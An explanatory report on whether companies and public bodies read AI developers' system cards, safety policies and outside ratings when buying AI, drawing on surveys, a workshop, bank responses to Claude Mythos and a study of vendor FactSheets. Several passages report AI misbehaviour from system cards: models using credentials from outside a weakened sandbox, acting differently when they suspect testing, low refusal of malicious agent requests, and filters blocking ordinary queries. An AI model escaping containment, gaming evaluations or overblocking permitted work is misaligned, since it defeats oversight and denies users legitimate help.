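# Whether enterprise buyers use AI developers' system cards, safety policies and outside safety ratings

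## The documents, the ratings and what counts as using them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence publish documents about the safety of their models, and outside groups publish safety ratings of the companies. Banks, hospitals, ministries and other organisations that buy AI could use this material when they choose a supplier. Whether they do matters for AI policy, because one argument for leaving safety work voluntary is that customers will favour developers that test carefully and report openly. That argument works only if buyers read what developers publish or rely on someone who has.

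In this report, "enterprise buyer" means the people in an organisation who choose, vet and approve an AI supplier. They include procurement, security, legal, risk and technical staff, who usually have different needs. A security analyst and a contract lawyer working on the same purchase, for example, may want quite different things from the supplier.

### Four kinds of material

A model card is a developer's document on one AI model, covering its intended use, test results and known limits. The format comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google. Researchers had already found that commercial systems, including face recognition, made more errors on some groups of people than on others, but these errors came to light only once the systems were in use. To address this, the paper proposed a record of one to two pages with nine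 sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The quantitative analyses break down test results by group, so that a good average cannot hide a bad result for, say, older women. The paper includes two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

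Mitchell and colleagues named seven audiences for model cards: organisations deciding whether to adopt a technology, machine-learning practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, individuals with some knowledge of the field, and people affected by a model's outputs. They also suggested that developers might have a commercial motive to fill in the cards, because potential users could then compare models and pick the right one for their purpose. This is an early form of the claim that buyers reward disclosure, and the paper presents it as an expectation.

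A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. It is longer than a model card and covers the model as deployed, including its safety tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single underlying model that the company released in two forms. The two differ in that Fable has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, which a description of the underlying model alone would leave out.

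*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, traces the idea to Meta, whose researchers argued that risk arises where data, model and product meet. The paper sorts the contents of a system card into four categories: overview and intended use, model and data details, evaluation results, and limitations and known biases. It treats the limitations as the most actionable part for an adopter, who can respond to a known weakness by adding a filter or a human check. However, the paper argues for its own extended card format, and it bases its account of what adopters need on reasoning about risk management rather than on observing adopters at work.

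Developers don't name these documents consistently. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models, and Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a Transparency Note. Meta has a library of 22 system cards, most of which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Usage varies even within one company. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction of "model card" to "system card" on one page, but a later entry refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". A manager who tells a survey that her firm reads model cards could therefore mean any of these documents.

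System cards have changed more in length than in name. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic's card for those two models ran to 319 pages and that readers have to skip parts of a card that long. He reviews these cards regularly, and few procurement officers can spend as much time on them. The card he discussed in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) had 244 pages. OpenAI's cards are much shorter, and in *GPT 5.5* (2026) he called one of them stingy by comparison.

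A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve policies were public. Under a typical rule, if tests show that a model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards before release and more strictly protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. All twelve policies contain deployment safeguards, nine contain conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier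 developers to publish a framework of this kind.

These policies mainly govern the developer's own conduct, and most of the harms they cover would fall on the general public. Cohere's policy is closer than most to a customer's ordinary worries because it covers insecure code and illegally discriminatory outputs. The others might still matter to a buyer, because if a developer promises to halt a deployment under certain conditions, its product might arrive late or not at all.

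A lab rating is a grade or score that an outside body gives an AI developer for its safety practices or transparency. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, publishes letter grades in its AI Safety Index, and a group of academics scores developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Raters draw heavily on developers' system cards and safety policies. A rating is far quicker to read than a card, but it applies to the whole company, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between two models from the same developer.

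### The contents of one system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for the model is a fair example of the longer system cards. It opens with the tests required by the company's frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 relates to the synthesis of known weapons and CB-2 to the synthesis of novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and deploys the model with the expanded biological safeguards already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

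Anthropic judges the model far from able to replace its own scientists and engineers in AI research, and the company's internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues ends its developer did not intend, as low. It argues for that rating in a separate document, its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone.

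The card also reports that Opus 5.5 equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation Anthropic includes, though the company sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters wrongly block. In conversations of several turns, Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards that customers get, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models compared.

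A buyer's stake varies widely between these chapters. A buyer can lose its own data to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that an AI agent then obeys, and can lose working time to overcautious filters. If a stranger uses the same model to help build a weapon, the buyer suffers no more than anyone else does. An insurance company therefore has a clear commercial reason to read about prompt injection and hardly any to read about CB-2. Frontier safety work aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable models, such as weapons uplift, large cyberattacks or loss of control, and mostly addresses risks in which the buyer has little stake of its own. Evidence that customers consult system cards would therefore not show whether they care about frontier safety.

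Readers also need knowledge from outside the card to interpret it. Anthropic explains the CB-2 judgment by saying that the model's failures limit its ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise". That wording matches the new threshold in version 3.3 of the company's policy, a change thezvi noticed in May. The earlier test was whether a model could significantly help people seeking to make novel weapons. He thought the new test was harder to meet and therefore weakened the policy, and he objected that the Opus 4.8 card called the change a clarification. Someone who read only the Opus 5.5 card would learn that the model fell short of CB-2, but not that the threshold had changed.

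Anthropic has since published a newer card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. The card has the same headings on biology, AI research and misalignment, and specialists dispute parts of it. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), accepted the company's decision on CB-2 but rejected its decision that the AI research threshold had not been crossed. He cited a METR estimate, for a different internal model, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, potentially as much as 3.

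### How a company buys a model

A purchase usually begins when a department wants a model for customer service or coding, and someone draws up a shortlist. A lab rating or a system card could be a reason to include or drop a supplier at this point. Next, security staff send the supplier a questionnaire, and lawyers examine how it handles data and who is liable for errors. A card could then serve as evidence about the model, alongside the usual evidence about the supplier. The parties then sign a contract, which could require the developer to give notice when it changes its safety policy or replaces the model. At renewal, often a year or more later, the buyer can compare the current card with the one it saw at the start. Many buyers go through these stages with a cloud company as an intermediary. Opus 5.5, for example, is available through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure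 as well as from Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

The usual evidence about a supplier is a security attestation, which is an outside auditor's report or certificate on the supplier's controls, such as a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It covers how the supplier protects information and runs its systems, not what a model can do or will refuse to do. Some buyers also ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, which also does not cover the behaviour of any particular model.

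A buyer's lawyers may treat a safety measure as a privacy term. For example, customers who want Fable 5 must let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days, a condition thezvi listed among the reasons to choose a different model. A legal team could argue over that condition for weeks without opening the system card.

Frequent releases make system cards harder to keep up with. Anthropic released new models three times in ten weeks in 2026, on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. A company that reviews its supplier only when it renews each August would not consider any of these releases until the following August, unless someone had the job of reading each card when it was published.

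### Five steps of use

"Using" a safety document can range from filing it to paying for what it contains. The table lists five steps and the evidence that would establish each.

| Step | What the buyer does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Request it | Asks the supplier for the document, demands it in a tender or questionnaire, or looks for it where it is public | Tender texts, questionnaires, correspondence |
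| Open it | Someone involved in the purchase reads at least part of its safety content | Access logs, interviews, notes that cite particular passages |
| Understand it | That person can state correctly what a finding means for the planned use and what it leaves open | Comprehension tests, risk assessments that apply a finding correctly |
| Change a decision because of it | The buyer picks another model, narrows the use, or adds a control or contract term that it would not otherwise have chosen | Successive drafts of the decision, experiments that give the document to some buyers and withhold it from others |
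| Pay more or less because of it | The buyer accepts a higher price, or insists on a lower one, because of the document | Bids, contract prices, experiments in which buyers trade safety against price |

Evidence gets scarcer further down the table. Tenders that mention model cards are easy to count, but to show that a document changed a decision, a researcher has to know what the buyer would have done without it, and managers' recollections in surveys are a poor guide to that. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 model cards and reported that they had a moderate effect on model downloads. This makes it more plausible that documentation affects choices, but it is not a substitute for evidence about purchases, because a developer can try out a free model without making a commitment or going through legal review.

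Price is even harder to isolate, because developers release safety improvements together with other changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as a major improvement in performance, 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5 and the best scorer to date on the company's automated behavioural audit. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced faster output and a lower price for Fable 5.2. If either model sells well, the sales figures will not show how many customers, if any, chose it for its safety results.

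### Hard cases

Suppose a compliance officer downloads the Opus 5.5 card, attaches it to the supplier's file and ticks a box. She has requested the document and done nothing further with it. The case is harder to classify if company rules bar any supplier without a card, because the card's existence can then affect the decision even if nobody reads it. Such a rule gives developers a reason to publish a card but no reason to make it a good one.

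In the table above, opening a system card means reading its safety content. An engineer who studies the benchmark table and skips the safety chapters doesn't meet that definition, and if the coding scores persuade him to switch models, he has used the card as a product brochure. A survey question about just whether staff read model cards would still count him. If he reads the pages on prompt injection to protect his own software, he does meet the definition, because those are safety results, but this doesn't show whether he is interested in the risks of weapons or loss of control.

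Of the three buyers, the one who reads only press coverage is the hardest to classify, because the coverage can be informative. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also reported that the new models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A buyer who postpones a deployment because of that article has not opened the card, but if the finding came from Anthropic's published safety material, he has still changed a decision because of that material, indirectly.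 The later steps can happen without the earlier ones, so a search for buyers who personally read system cards would miss him.

Buyers who read about a card second-hand may miss some of its findings. The safety paragraph in Anthropic's launch post for Opus 5.5 mentions the record audit scores and better resistance to prompt injection, says the company's alignment testing is broader than before but "still has limits", and refers readers to the card. It leaves out the low refusal rate for malicious requests, which is in the card's executive summary, one click away. Some buyers will give the whole card to an AI model and ask for the main points, as thezvi did with Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 would not answer questions about its own card. Buyers who rely on such a summary or on press coverage have understood the card only if they can say what a finding means for their intended use.

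A buyer's changed decision can also favor the less careful developer. According to thezvi, something like 5% of ordinary queries set off Fable 5's safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. A biology company might read the card closely, understand it and buy from a rival with looser filters. It would have gone through the first four steps.

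## What is known about companies reading safety documents

In March 2026 techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, held a half-day discussion between buyers and sellers of AI about how organisations choose it. According to its report, *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (May 2026), buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement professionals do not yet know how to interpret them. Although this finding comes from a discussion, it is about the most direct evidence there is on whether companies read safety documents.

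### The techUK workshop

The participants were AI vendors, procurement professionals, lawyers, risk managers, consultants and policy professionals. Phil Belzar, who leads on AI and automation at Crown Commercial Service, a central purchasing body of the British government, gave the keynote. Partners from T3, an AI governance consultancy, discussed risks that buyers underestimate. Maria Axente, founder of the firm Responsible Intelligence, argued that organisations should treat procurement as part of governance. techUK's advance programme also listed a panel of vendors and adopters, followed by discussions in which facilitators would collect procurement teams' concerns and the questions vendors commonly get.

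Vendors attended and know what customers ask them for, so the finding need not depend on buyers' recollections of their own diligence, which tend to be flattering. People who spend half a day discussing AI procurement also probably know more about it than most of their colleagues. If even they seldom see a request for a model card, the average buyer may ask for one even less often. However, some participants sell advice on AI governance, which gives them a commercial reason to find buyers unprepared.

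A workshop like this can show that informed buyers and sellers consider it normal not to ask, but it can't measure how often buyers do ask. techUK's published summary doesn't give the number of participants or requests, so "rarely" could mean one purchase in ten or one in two hundred.

Some employees may also read system cards without requesting them, since an engineer can download one from the developer's website and procurement staff may never hear about it. The finding is therefore mostly evidence about procurement staff, and about suppliers that build finished products on someone else's model and don't share their own documentation.

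The explanation techUK gives for the lack of requests, that staff can't interpret the cards, also deserves some caution. The same summary describes vendors' disclosures as largely inadequate and says that buyers lack either the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand more. Staff who could interpret a card may still not ask for it because they expect it to contain little, or because the risks it describes would mostly fall on other people. Training would help staff interpret the cards but do little about these other two reasons. Participants also discussed certifying individual AI products, as distinct from accrediting the organisations that make them, which would let buyers rely on someone else's reading of the documents.

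### What the surveys asked

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 reached more people. Ncontracts, which sells vendor-management software to banks and credit unions, surveyed financial-services staff for *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026* (2026). EDUCAUSE (2025), an association for people who run technology in higher education, polled its members on AI procurement. The venture investor Mallun Yen described her firm's survey of executives in a commentary for Fortune, *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (2026). The trade press covered two other surveys. Subscription Insider's *Survey: 77% Reevaluate AI Vendors at Least Every Six Months* describes one by Madrona, a venture capital firm, and EMARKETER's *Most B2B buyers are evaluating AI products without formal steering committees* describes one by Responsive, which sells software for answering tenders.

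| Survey | Sample | Sponsor | Closest question, with published answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ncontracts | 173 financial-services staff, November 2025 to January 2026 | Seller of vendor-management software | How the organisation assesses or monitors vendors' use of AI (select all that apply): collecting vendor documentation, 51%; adding usage language to the contract, 41%; verbal communication with the vendor, 26%; not monitoring, 20%; also sending questionnaires, documenting risks internally, unsure |
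| EDUCAUSE | 270 responses from members, 12–14 May 2025 | Membership association | Factors reviewed when buying AI: security of institutional data, 86%; compliance with data laws, 86%; use of institutional data to train models, 77%; algorithmic bias, 30% (the lowest) |
| Yen | 123 chief executives, other senior executives and vice-presidents | Venture firm investing in enterprise AI | Primary obstacle: no capacity to research and test new tools, about one third |
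| Madrona, in Subscription Insider | 150 senior enterprise decision-makers, published August 2026 | Venture firm | How often they re-evaluate AI tools: rolling or as needed, 29%; monthly, 14%; quarterly, 21%; every six months, 13% |
| Responsive, in EMARKETER | Business buyers worldwide, July 2025 | Seller of tender-response software | Internal review of AI products: review board or steering committee, 28% (the least common method) |

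None of the answers in the table mentions a model card, a system card, a frontier safety policy or a lab rating. The closest is "collecting vendor documentation" in the Ncontracts survey, which rose from 36% to 51% in a year. Ncontracts says the share almost doubled, but by its own figures it increased by 42%. Ncontracts reported 173 respondents, so 51% is roughly 88 people. They had no way to specify what they collected, which could have been a SOC 2 report, a privacy policy, a letter confirming that a product contains AI, or a model card.

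Most of the suppliers that these respondents oversee, such as core banking processors, card processors, credit data services and cloud providers, are not AI developers. If one of them builds a chatbot on a frontier model, the model developer's system card describes a component of the product, and the bank may have no contract with that developer. Often the bank doesn't know the component is there, so it can't look up the card. Of the respondents, 72% said their institution was only partly aware of which vendors use AI, and another 16% had not assessed the matter.

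Staff who review vendors would also struggle to find the time to read safety documents. In 63% of the programmes, one or two dedicated employees do the work, and more than half of the programmes cover 300 vendors or more. When surveyed by Ncontracts, 43% said their biggest day-to-day difficulty was getting timely and accurate documents from vendors. For 61%, the main reason for doing the work was to meet regulatory requirements, which suggests that staff will mostly read what an examiner might ask about.

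Ncontracts also asked respondents for their top three AI-related concerns about vendors. Data privacy and security came first with 83%, followed by compliance with 66%, operational failure with 61%, models that nobody can explain with 54%, and bias with 44%. These add up to 308%, slightly more than the 300% that three choices each would allow, so hardly anyone can have named weapons, large cyberattacks by AI or loss of control, either because they didn't think of them or because Ncontracts didn't offer them.

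Ncontracts writes in its report's closing recommendations that more mature teams are starting to request "artifacts such as model cards, impact assessments, and fairness audits." The company has more than 5,000 financial institutions as customers, so it may well have seen some of them do this. But it gives no figures, and it sells software for storing such documents.

The EDUCAUSE poll supports a slightly firmer inference that safety testing and model documentation were not among the answers offered. Respondents chose algorithmic bias least often, at 30%, so either one would have scored at least that much if it had been listed. A result that high would have been worth reporting, but EDUCAUSE's discussion of the results mentions neither. Respondents could also write comments, and the addition that EDUCAUSE highlights is accessibility for people with disabilities, on which universities have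 legal duties.

One respondent hoped that a new version of HECVAT, a standard questionnaire that universities send to suppliers, would help, but complained that vendors had not started using it. The new version includes a module on AI. Only 36% of institutions with a process for buying AI reviewed products after purchase to account for new functions. This was a quick poll, and EDUCAUSE could not link answers to institutions, so several colleagues may have answered for the same university. Universities also have different legal obligations from companies, but they leave vetting largely to the same kinds of people. Technology staff took part at 94% of respondents' institutions and cybersecurity and privacy staff at 85%, and these staff are likely to ask about data first.

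A third of the respondents to Yen's survey, about 40 people, said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. They described many options with similar marketing, and 69% of the tools they mentioned came up only once. Yen reports that executives want to see a product work on their own data before they commit, but such a trial takes up limited time that they could spend reading safety documents. A trial is the better use of that time for judging whether the product is any good, but it will rarely reveal the failures that a developer finds through thousands of deliberate attacks. Yen was writing for founders who want to sell to these executives, and she invests in such founders, so her emphasis on what closes a deal is unsurprising. Fortune published the piece as commentary, and its reporters were not involved in the survey.

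If 77% of large buyers re-evaluate their AI suppliers at least every six months, as the Madrona figures indicate, they could read new system cards at least twice a year as part of those reviews. That would also bring the reviews closer to the pace at which developers release models. Subscription Insider notes that the survey doesn't show how many reviews end in a switch. It is also unclear what the reviewers look at.

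In Responsive's survey, 80% of business buyers in the technology industry said they used generative AI as much as traditional search when they researched vendors. A buyer who asks a chatbot to compare two developers may get a finding from a system card without knowing that the card exists, and so would not report using it, even in a survey that asked.

Broader surveys of supplier risk cover much the same priorities as those of the Ncontracts respondents. KPMG (2026) surveyed 851 organisations and found that regulatory compliance and cyber risk now drive their work on third parties. ProcessUnity's *The State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) lists topics including how long assessments take, how suppliers respond to questionnaires and how often breaches occur. These topics concern the process of checking suppliers, and a company could score well on all of them without reading any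 document about a model. A survey covered by Supply Chain Dive found that nearly half of enterprise buyers had switched software providers to get better AI features.

### Advice to read and evidence of reading

Searching for evidence that companies read safety documents mostly turns up articles advising them to. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026), a careful example, advises customers to review the results of safety tests, bias assessments and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and to ask for the supporting documentation. It also advises them to check whether the tests match the planned use, because a model tested as a consumer chatbot may be unsuitable for supporting healthcare decisions. A buyer who followed this advice would have requested, opened and understood the material,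 and might well have changed a decision because of it.

The law firm Katten suggests that customers can learn about a model's guardrails and performance by reading its model card and talking to the provider. Nemko Digital, part of a testing business, recommends using the Foundation Model Transparency Index as a first filter, favouring developers with high scores and looking harder at those with low ones. KPMG also promotes system cards, but mainly to organisations that need to write them for their own AI systems.

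All of these recommendations come from firms that sell help with following them. Advisers recommend what their clients neglect, but also what every competent client already does, so the advice is very weak evidence of how many buyers read system cards. It also looks ambitious next to the Ncontracts figures. The National Law Review article recommends that buyers compare a vendor's red-teaming with the intended deployment, but the typical bank has one or two people for several hundred vendors and an incomplete list of which ones use AI.

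Sweeney (2026) argues in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, an opinion piece for Newsweek, that software vendors should share responsibility for results and that buyers should insist, before they sign, on proof that the product works and pays for itself. She also worries about lock-in and surprise renewal prices. A company could follow all of this advice without reading any safety documents.

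Accounts from people who have watched companies buy AI are stronger evidence. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consultancy West Monroe, has moved clients between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He told TechTarget, in *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* (2026), that most users find the platforms roughly equivalent, so the choice depends on cost, change management and risk. By "risk" he seems to have meant risk to the buyers' own projects, though the word could also cover a developer's safety record. He described leaders who buy quickly for fear of missing out but also fear that a wrong choice could backfire.

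Anthropic revised its frontier safety policy in February 2026, which prompted the TechTarget article. The company dropped a commitment not to train more capable models without proven safety measures and adopted a system of roadmaps and risk reports instead. TechTarget presented the change, along with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses, as a supplier risk for chief information officers. It quoted the analyst Dion Hinchliffe, who said they want vendors with "durable governance principles". The trade press for corporate technology buyers has therefore covered a frontier safety policy as something relevant to their interests. However, Hinchliffe's remark was about chief information officers in general and did not identify one who had read either version of the policy or moved a contract because of it.

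The Business Times' *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth*, an opinion article from September 2026, draws on the writer's conversations with large companies in Asia. The writer thinks more safety and alignment work by developers does not by itself make a chief executive more willing to connect an agent to payroll or customer records. According to the writer, companies first want to know what they are accepting when they give a model access to their data and workflows. A system card might answer part of that question, but the writer's account suggests that these companies have not found the answer in what developers already publish.

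### Companies that cite or act on the disclosures

ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use to run internal workflows, is the closest example of a named company that openly consults system cards. Its *Third-Party Model Card* covers eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that ServiceNow provides to its own customers. Each entry has a "Source" field that names the developer's system card or model card. The other fields give the provider, version, licence and how ServiceNow uses the model. For example, ServiceNow uses Claude Opus 4.6 for reasoning and writing code in a tool called Build Agent.

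Someone at ServiceNow has clearly looked for these documents and wants customers to be able to find them. The entries give no reason for choosing one model over another and repeat no safety findings. In the entry for GPT-5.2, the system card link goes to OpenAI's page introducing the model, an easy mistake to make when filling in a required field. ServiceNow may have studied the documents closely in an internal review, but ServiceNow's published card is no evidence of that. Customers receive a short form with a link, and would have to go to the developer's site to learn anything about safety.

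The banks that responded to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 did much more, though their response did not begin with a purchase. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it would not make it generally available. The company's researchers reported in a technical post that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. iTnews' *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic's Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* explained that this alarmed banks in particular because they run decades-old software alongside new systems and many of them use the same vendors. Anthropic invited JPMorgan Chase and technology and security companies to test the model privately and prepare defences under a programme called Project Glasswing.

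The news then reached other banks by several routes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos as US Urges* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that by 10 April Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing Mythos internally, with encouragement from US officials. On 12 April a coalition of security executives and former officials, convened by the Cloud Security Alliance, published a briefing calling the model "a step change". On 13 April Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, said the bank was "supplementing" its cyber defences. Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026) places that decision after the regulators' warning.

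Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan came closest to saying that his company had read a safety document. He missed the meeting in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, and told investors the following week, "Of course, we read about Mythos, which we're testing now". CIO Dive (2026), which covered that call and those of several other banks, does not mention a system card. Dimon may have meant Anthropic's own posts, a staff memo or the newspapers. Evident's *Much ado about Mythos* quotes him as saying that banks are rather well protected but that not everything they rely on is. JPMorgan's head of security had raised the same concern about suppliers in an open letter about a year earlier.

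As far as one can tell, running the model was what changed the banks' day-to-day work. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that large banks found hundreds to thousands of weaknesses of low or moderate severity in their own systems, and learned that Mythos could chain several minor ones into a serious one. In some cases they patched weaknesses in days that they might earlier have left for weeks. They shared their findings with smaller banks that had no access to the model. Anthropic also published recommendations for companies without access, but it is not known whether small banks read them. At least some politicians read what Anthropic had published. In June, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) quoted the company's statements about the model in a letter to six bank chiefs.

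These banks changed decisions because a developer disclosed a dangerous capability, so at least some enterprise buyers respond to such disclosures. They acted because attackers with a similar model could have broken into their systems, not because they were choosing an AI supplier. Several of them met only after the Treasury and the Fed summoned them, so it is hard to credit the published documents with the result. Nothing in the episode suggests that these banks would read a chapter on biological weapons, or prefer one developer to another because of it.

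### How much the silence proves

There are few reports of companies reading safety documents. How strongly this suggests that they don't read them depends on how likely we would be to hear about it if they did. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose surveys would report regular reading of safety documents 70% of the time if it were common among companies, and 10% of the time, through mistake or exaggeration, if it were not. If such surveys didn't report it, that would be fairly strong evidence that regular reading is uncommon. Someone who had put the chance that it is common at 50% would lower that estimate to 25%. The chance of surveys not reporting it is 30% if it is common and 90% if it is not, so the new estimate is (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%.

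If the surveys had no question about reading safety documents, they would report regular reading only when a respondent volunteered it, say 10% of the time if it were common and 5% if it were not. A survey that didn't mention regular reading would then be almost equally likely either way, at 90% and 95%, and would lower the estimated probability that it is common from 50% to just under 49%. Even five such surveys, fully independent of each other, would lower it only to about 43%, a smaller change than one good survey would make.

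The real surveys resemble the second case. In the Ncontracts survey, a bank employee who studied a system card every week could only have ticked "collecting vendor documentation", the same answer a colleague who files SOC 2 reports would give. The EDUCAUSE survey allowed comments, so respondents could have mentioned model cards, but people seldom write about things a survey doesn't ask about.

The techUK workshop is stronger evidence because its participants did address the question. If they would call requests rare 60% of the time when regular reading is uncommon, and 20% of the time when it is common, their statement lowers the estimated probability that it is common from 49% to about 24%. But the 20% may be too low. If engineers do most of the reading, on public websites and without procurement staff knowing, participants might call requests rare 40% of the time even if reading were common,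 and the estimate would fall only to 39%. So a reasonable person could be fairly confident that companies don't read these documents, or only mildly inclined to think so, depending on how much of the reading she thinks engineers do.

The scarcity of named companies is even weaker evidence than the surveys. A company has little to gain from publishing why it chose an AI supplier, and some reason to keep this from competitors and the suppliers it turned down. A private firm that rejected a model because of its system card would therefore probably not have told anyone outside the company. Public bodies, by contrast, often have to disclose their purchasing documents, so researchers could study what happened when US agencies sent vendors the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, a standard form for documenting an AI product.

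## What public bodies got when they asked vendors for AI documentation

Local governments across the United States have sent many AI vendors the same written questions, using the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet form. Researchers have read a batch of the replies, which are the best available guide to what buyers get when they ask for documentation. State and local governments set up the coalition in 2023 because they wanted practical tools for governing AI and often knew much less about a product than the company selling it. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used the form.

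### The form and the study

The FactSheet has 23 open questions about what a system does, how the vendor built and tested it, what data went into it, how well it performs and who oversees it. Vendors answer in text boxes, at any length. In practice a vendor has to submit a completed form to join the coalition, which keeps the forms in a registry that officials can search for products. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers.

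*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 20 hours of interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, including procurement, privacy and IT staff. The researchers also closely read 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025, some public and some with restricted access.

Two of the researchers scored the forms independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. They took their three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit, and applied it to four topics: intended use and its limits, governance, training data, and evaluation. These examples from the forms show what the scores meant for two of the questions.

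| Score | Meaning | Answer on training data | Answer on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no relevant information | Detector of objects in city streets: datasets "collected with proprietary methods" | Chatbot for staff: "high accuracy", with no figure |
| 2 | Some information, but no specifics or no method | Chatbot for residents: pages that government customers have already put on their websites | Chatbot for staff: precision of 79.5%, against a target of 90% |
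| 3 | Specific information, including the method | Writing assistant: a random sample of text from free personal accounts, with identifying details removed | No vendor got this score |

The researchers read the forms as experts, because earlier work had suggested that many officials couldn't assess technical claims. The scores therefore reflect what a knowledgeable reader could learn from a form, and an ordinary procurement officer might learn less. The scores don't measure whether a form led anyone to buy or reject a product.

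### What vendors disclosed

Vendors did best on intended use, which covers what the product is for and where it shouldn't be used. This is probably the easiest thing on the form for a vendor to explain, yet only 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. On training data, seven forms got the top score, ten the middle one and 22 the lowest. The form also invited vendors to share information about their responsible AI strategy, but many left the field blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

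Performance was the weakest area, with 21 of the 39 forms containing no results. In 18 of those 21, the vendor mentioned a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate, but gave no number. Most vendors who gave numbers either didn't describe their test data or described it only as internal or proprietary. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city that wants to put such a chatbot on its website would need to know which questions the vendor tried and who judged the answers. If most of the questions were about library opening hours, the 90% is a poor guide to how the chatbot would handle a question about the deadline for appealing an eviction. None of the vendors used a publicly available dataset, so a city couldn't compare one vendor's 90% with another's.

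Some vendors answered the performance question with business results. One reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure does not show how many mistakes the faster reports contain, though it may matter more to a manager than anything else on the form.

### Three purposes for one form

The people Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed wanted the form to advertise a product's value, help a government judge its quality, and start a working relationship.

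Vendors often used the documentation form to market their products. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on the form, which might be the first thing a customer saw about the product. Some buyers were happy with this. A finance specialist in a small city government wanted to know only how the product would solve the city's problem, not its technical details.

Other officials wanted to decide whether a product was good and safe enough for their own use. An AI programme manager in a larger city said she was always thinking about training data, because the technology put women and people of colour at more risk. Most of the vendors also supported more rigorous evaluation in principle, since it could distinguish good products from bad ones.

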